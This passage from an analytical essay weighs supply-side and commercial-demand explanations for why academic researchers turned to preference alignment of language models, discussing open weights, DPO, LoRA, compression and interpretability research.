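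| Question | Supply-side account | Commercial-demand account |
|---|---|---|
| What made the tools exist? | Takes them as given | Hopes of profit from language models in general explain most base models, LoRA and GPT-4; they explain DPO and QLoRA less well |
| What let academics use them? | Weights they could download and fit on their GPUs, licences that allowed research, and cheap methods | Company computers and internships, for academics who had access to them |
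| Why preference alignment? | A partial answer: DPO and free comparisons made this subject cheaper | Companies needed it, and academics expected funding, jobs or standing in return |

Each account is strongest on a different question, so an answer to one doesn't refute an answer to another. Academics needed capable weights to do this work, even if Meta released them for commercial reasons. Similarly, even if cost had held academics back, that doesn't explain why they wanted to work on preference alignment once they could afford it.

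The last question is the hardest because open weights made many subjects cheaper to study. An academic who downloaded LLaMA could have compressed it or studied its internal workings instead, as many researchers in the CSET study did with other open models. LoRA and QLoRA don't explain the choice of preference alignment either, since people use them for all kinds of fine-tuning.

DPO, TRL and UltraFeedback better explain why academics chose preference alignment. They made it easier relative to neighbouring topics, because they do little for someone who wants to compress a model or study its internals. DPO also made it easy to produce something new, since a researcher could change a few lines of code and compare the result with the original. Supply therefore partly explains the choice, but largely through contributions from universities rather than the weights that companies released.

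Compression is a problem for the commercial-demand account. Companies want smaller models because they cost less to run, and academics could work on compression without comparison data or a reward model. Mengzhou Xia did so before she turned to preference alignment. If commercial demand had determined what academics worked on, research on compression should have grown about as fast as research on preference alignment. Nobody seems to have counted the papers on each carefully enough to tell whether it did.

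Some academics evidently choose a subject because it interests them and they have the means to study it, even without a commercial reason. Companies had less immediate use for interpretability, the study of how models work inside, than for preference alignment, yet academics had been studying GPT-2's internals for years before ChatGPT and continued with newer models. Academics may have taken up preference alignment for the same reasons, although few tried it on GPT-2, perhaps because the model was too weak for the results to be worth publishing.
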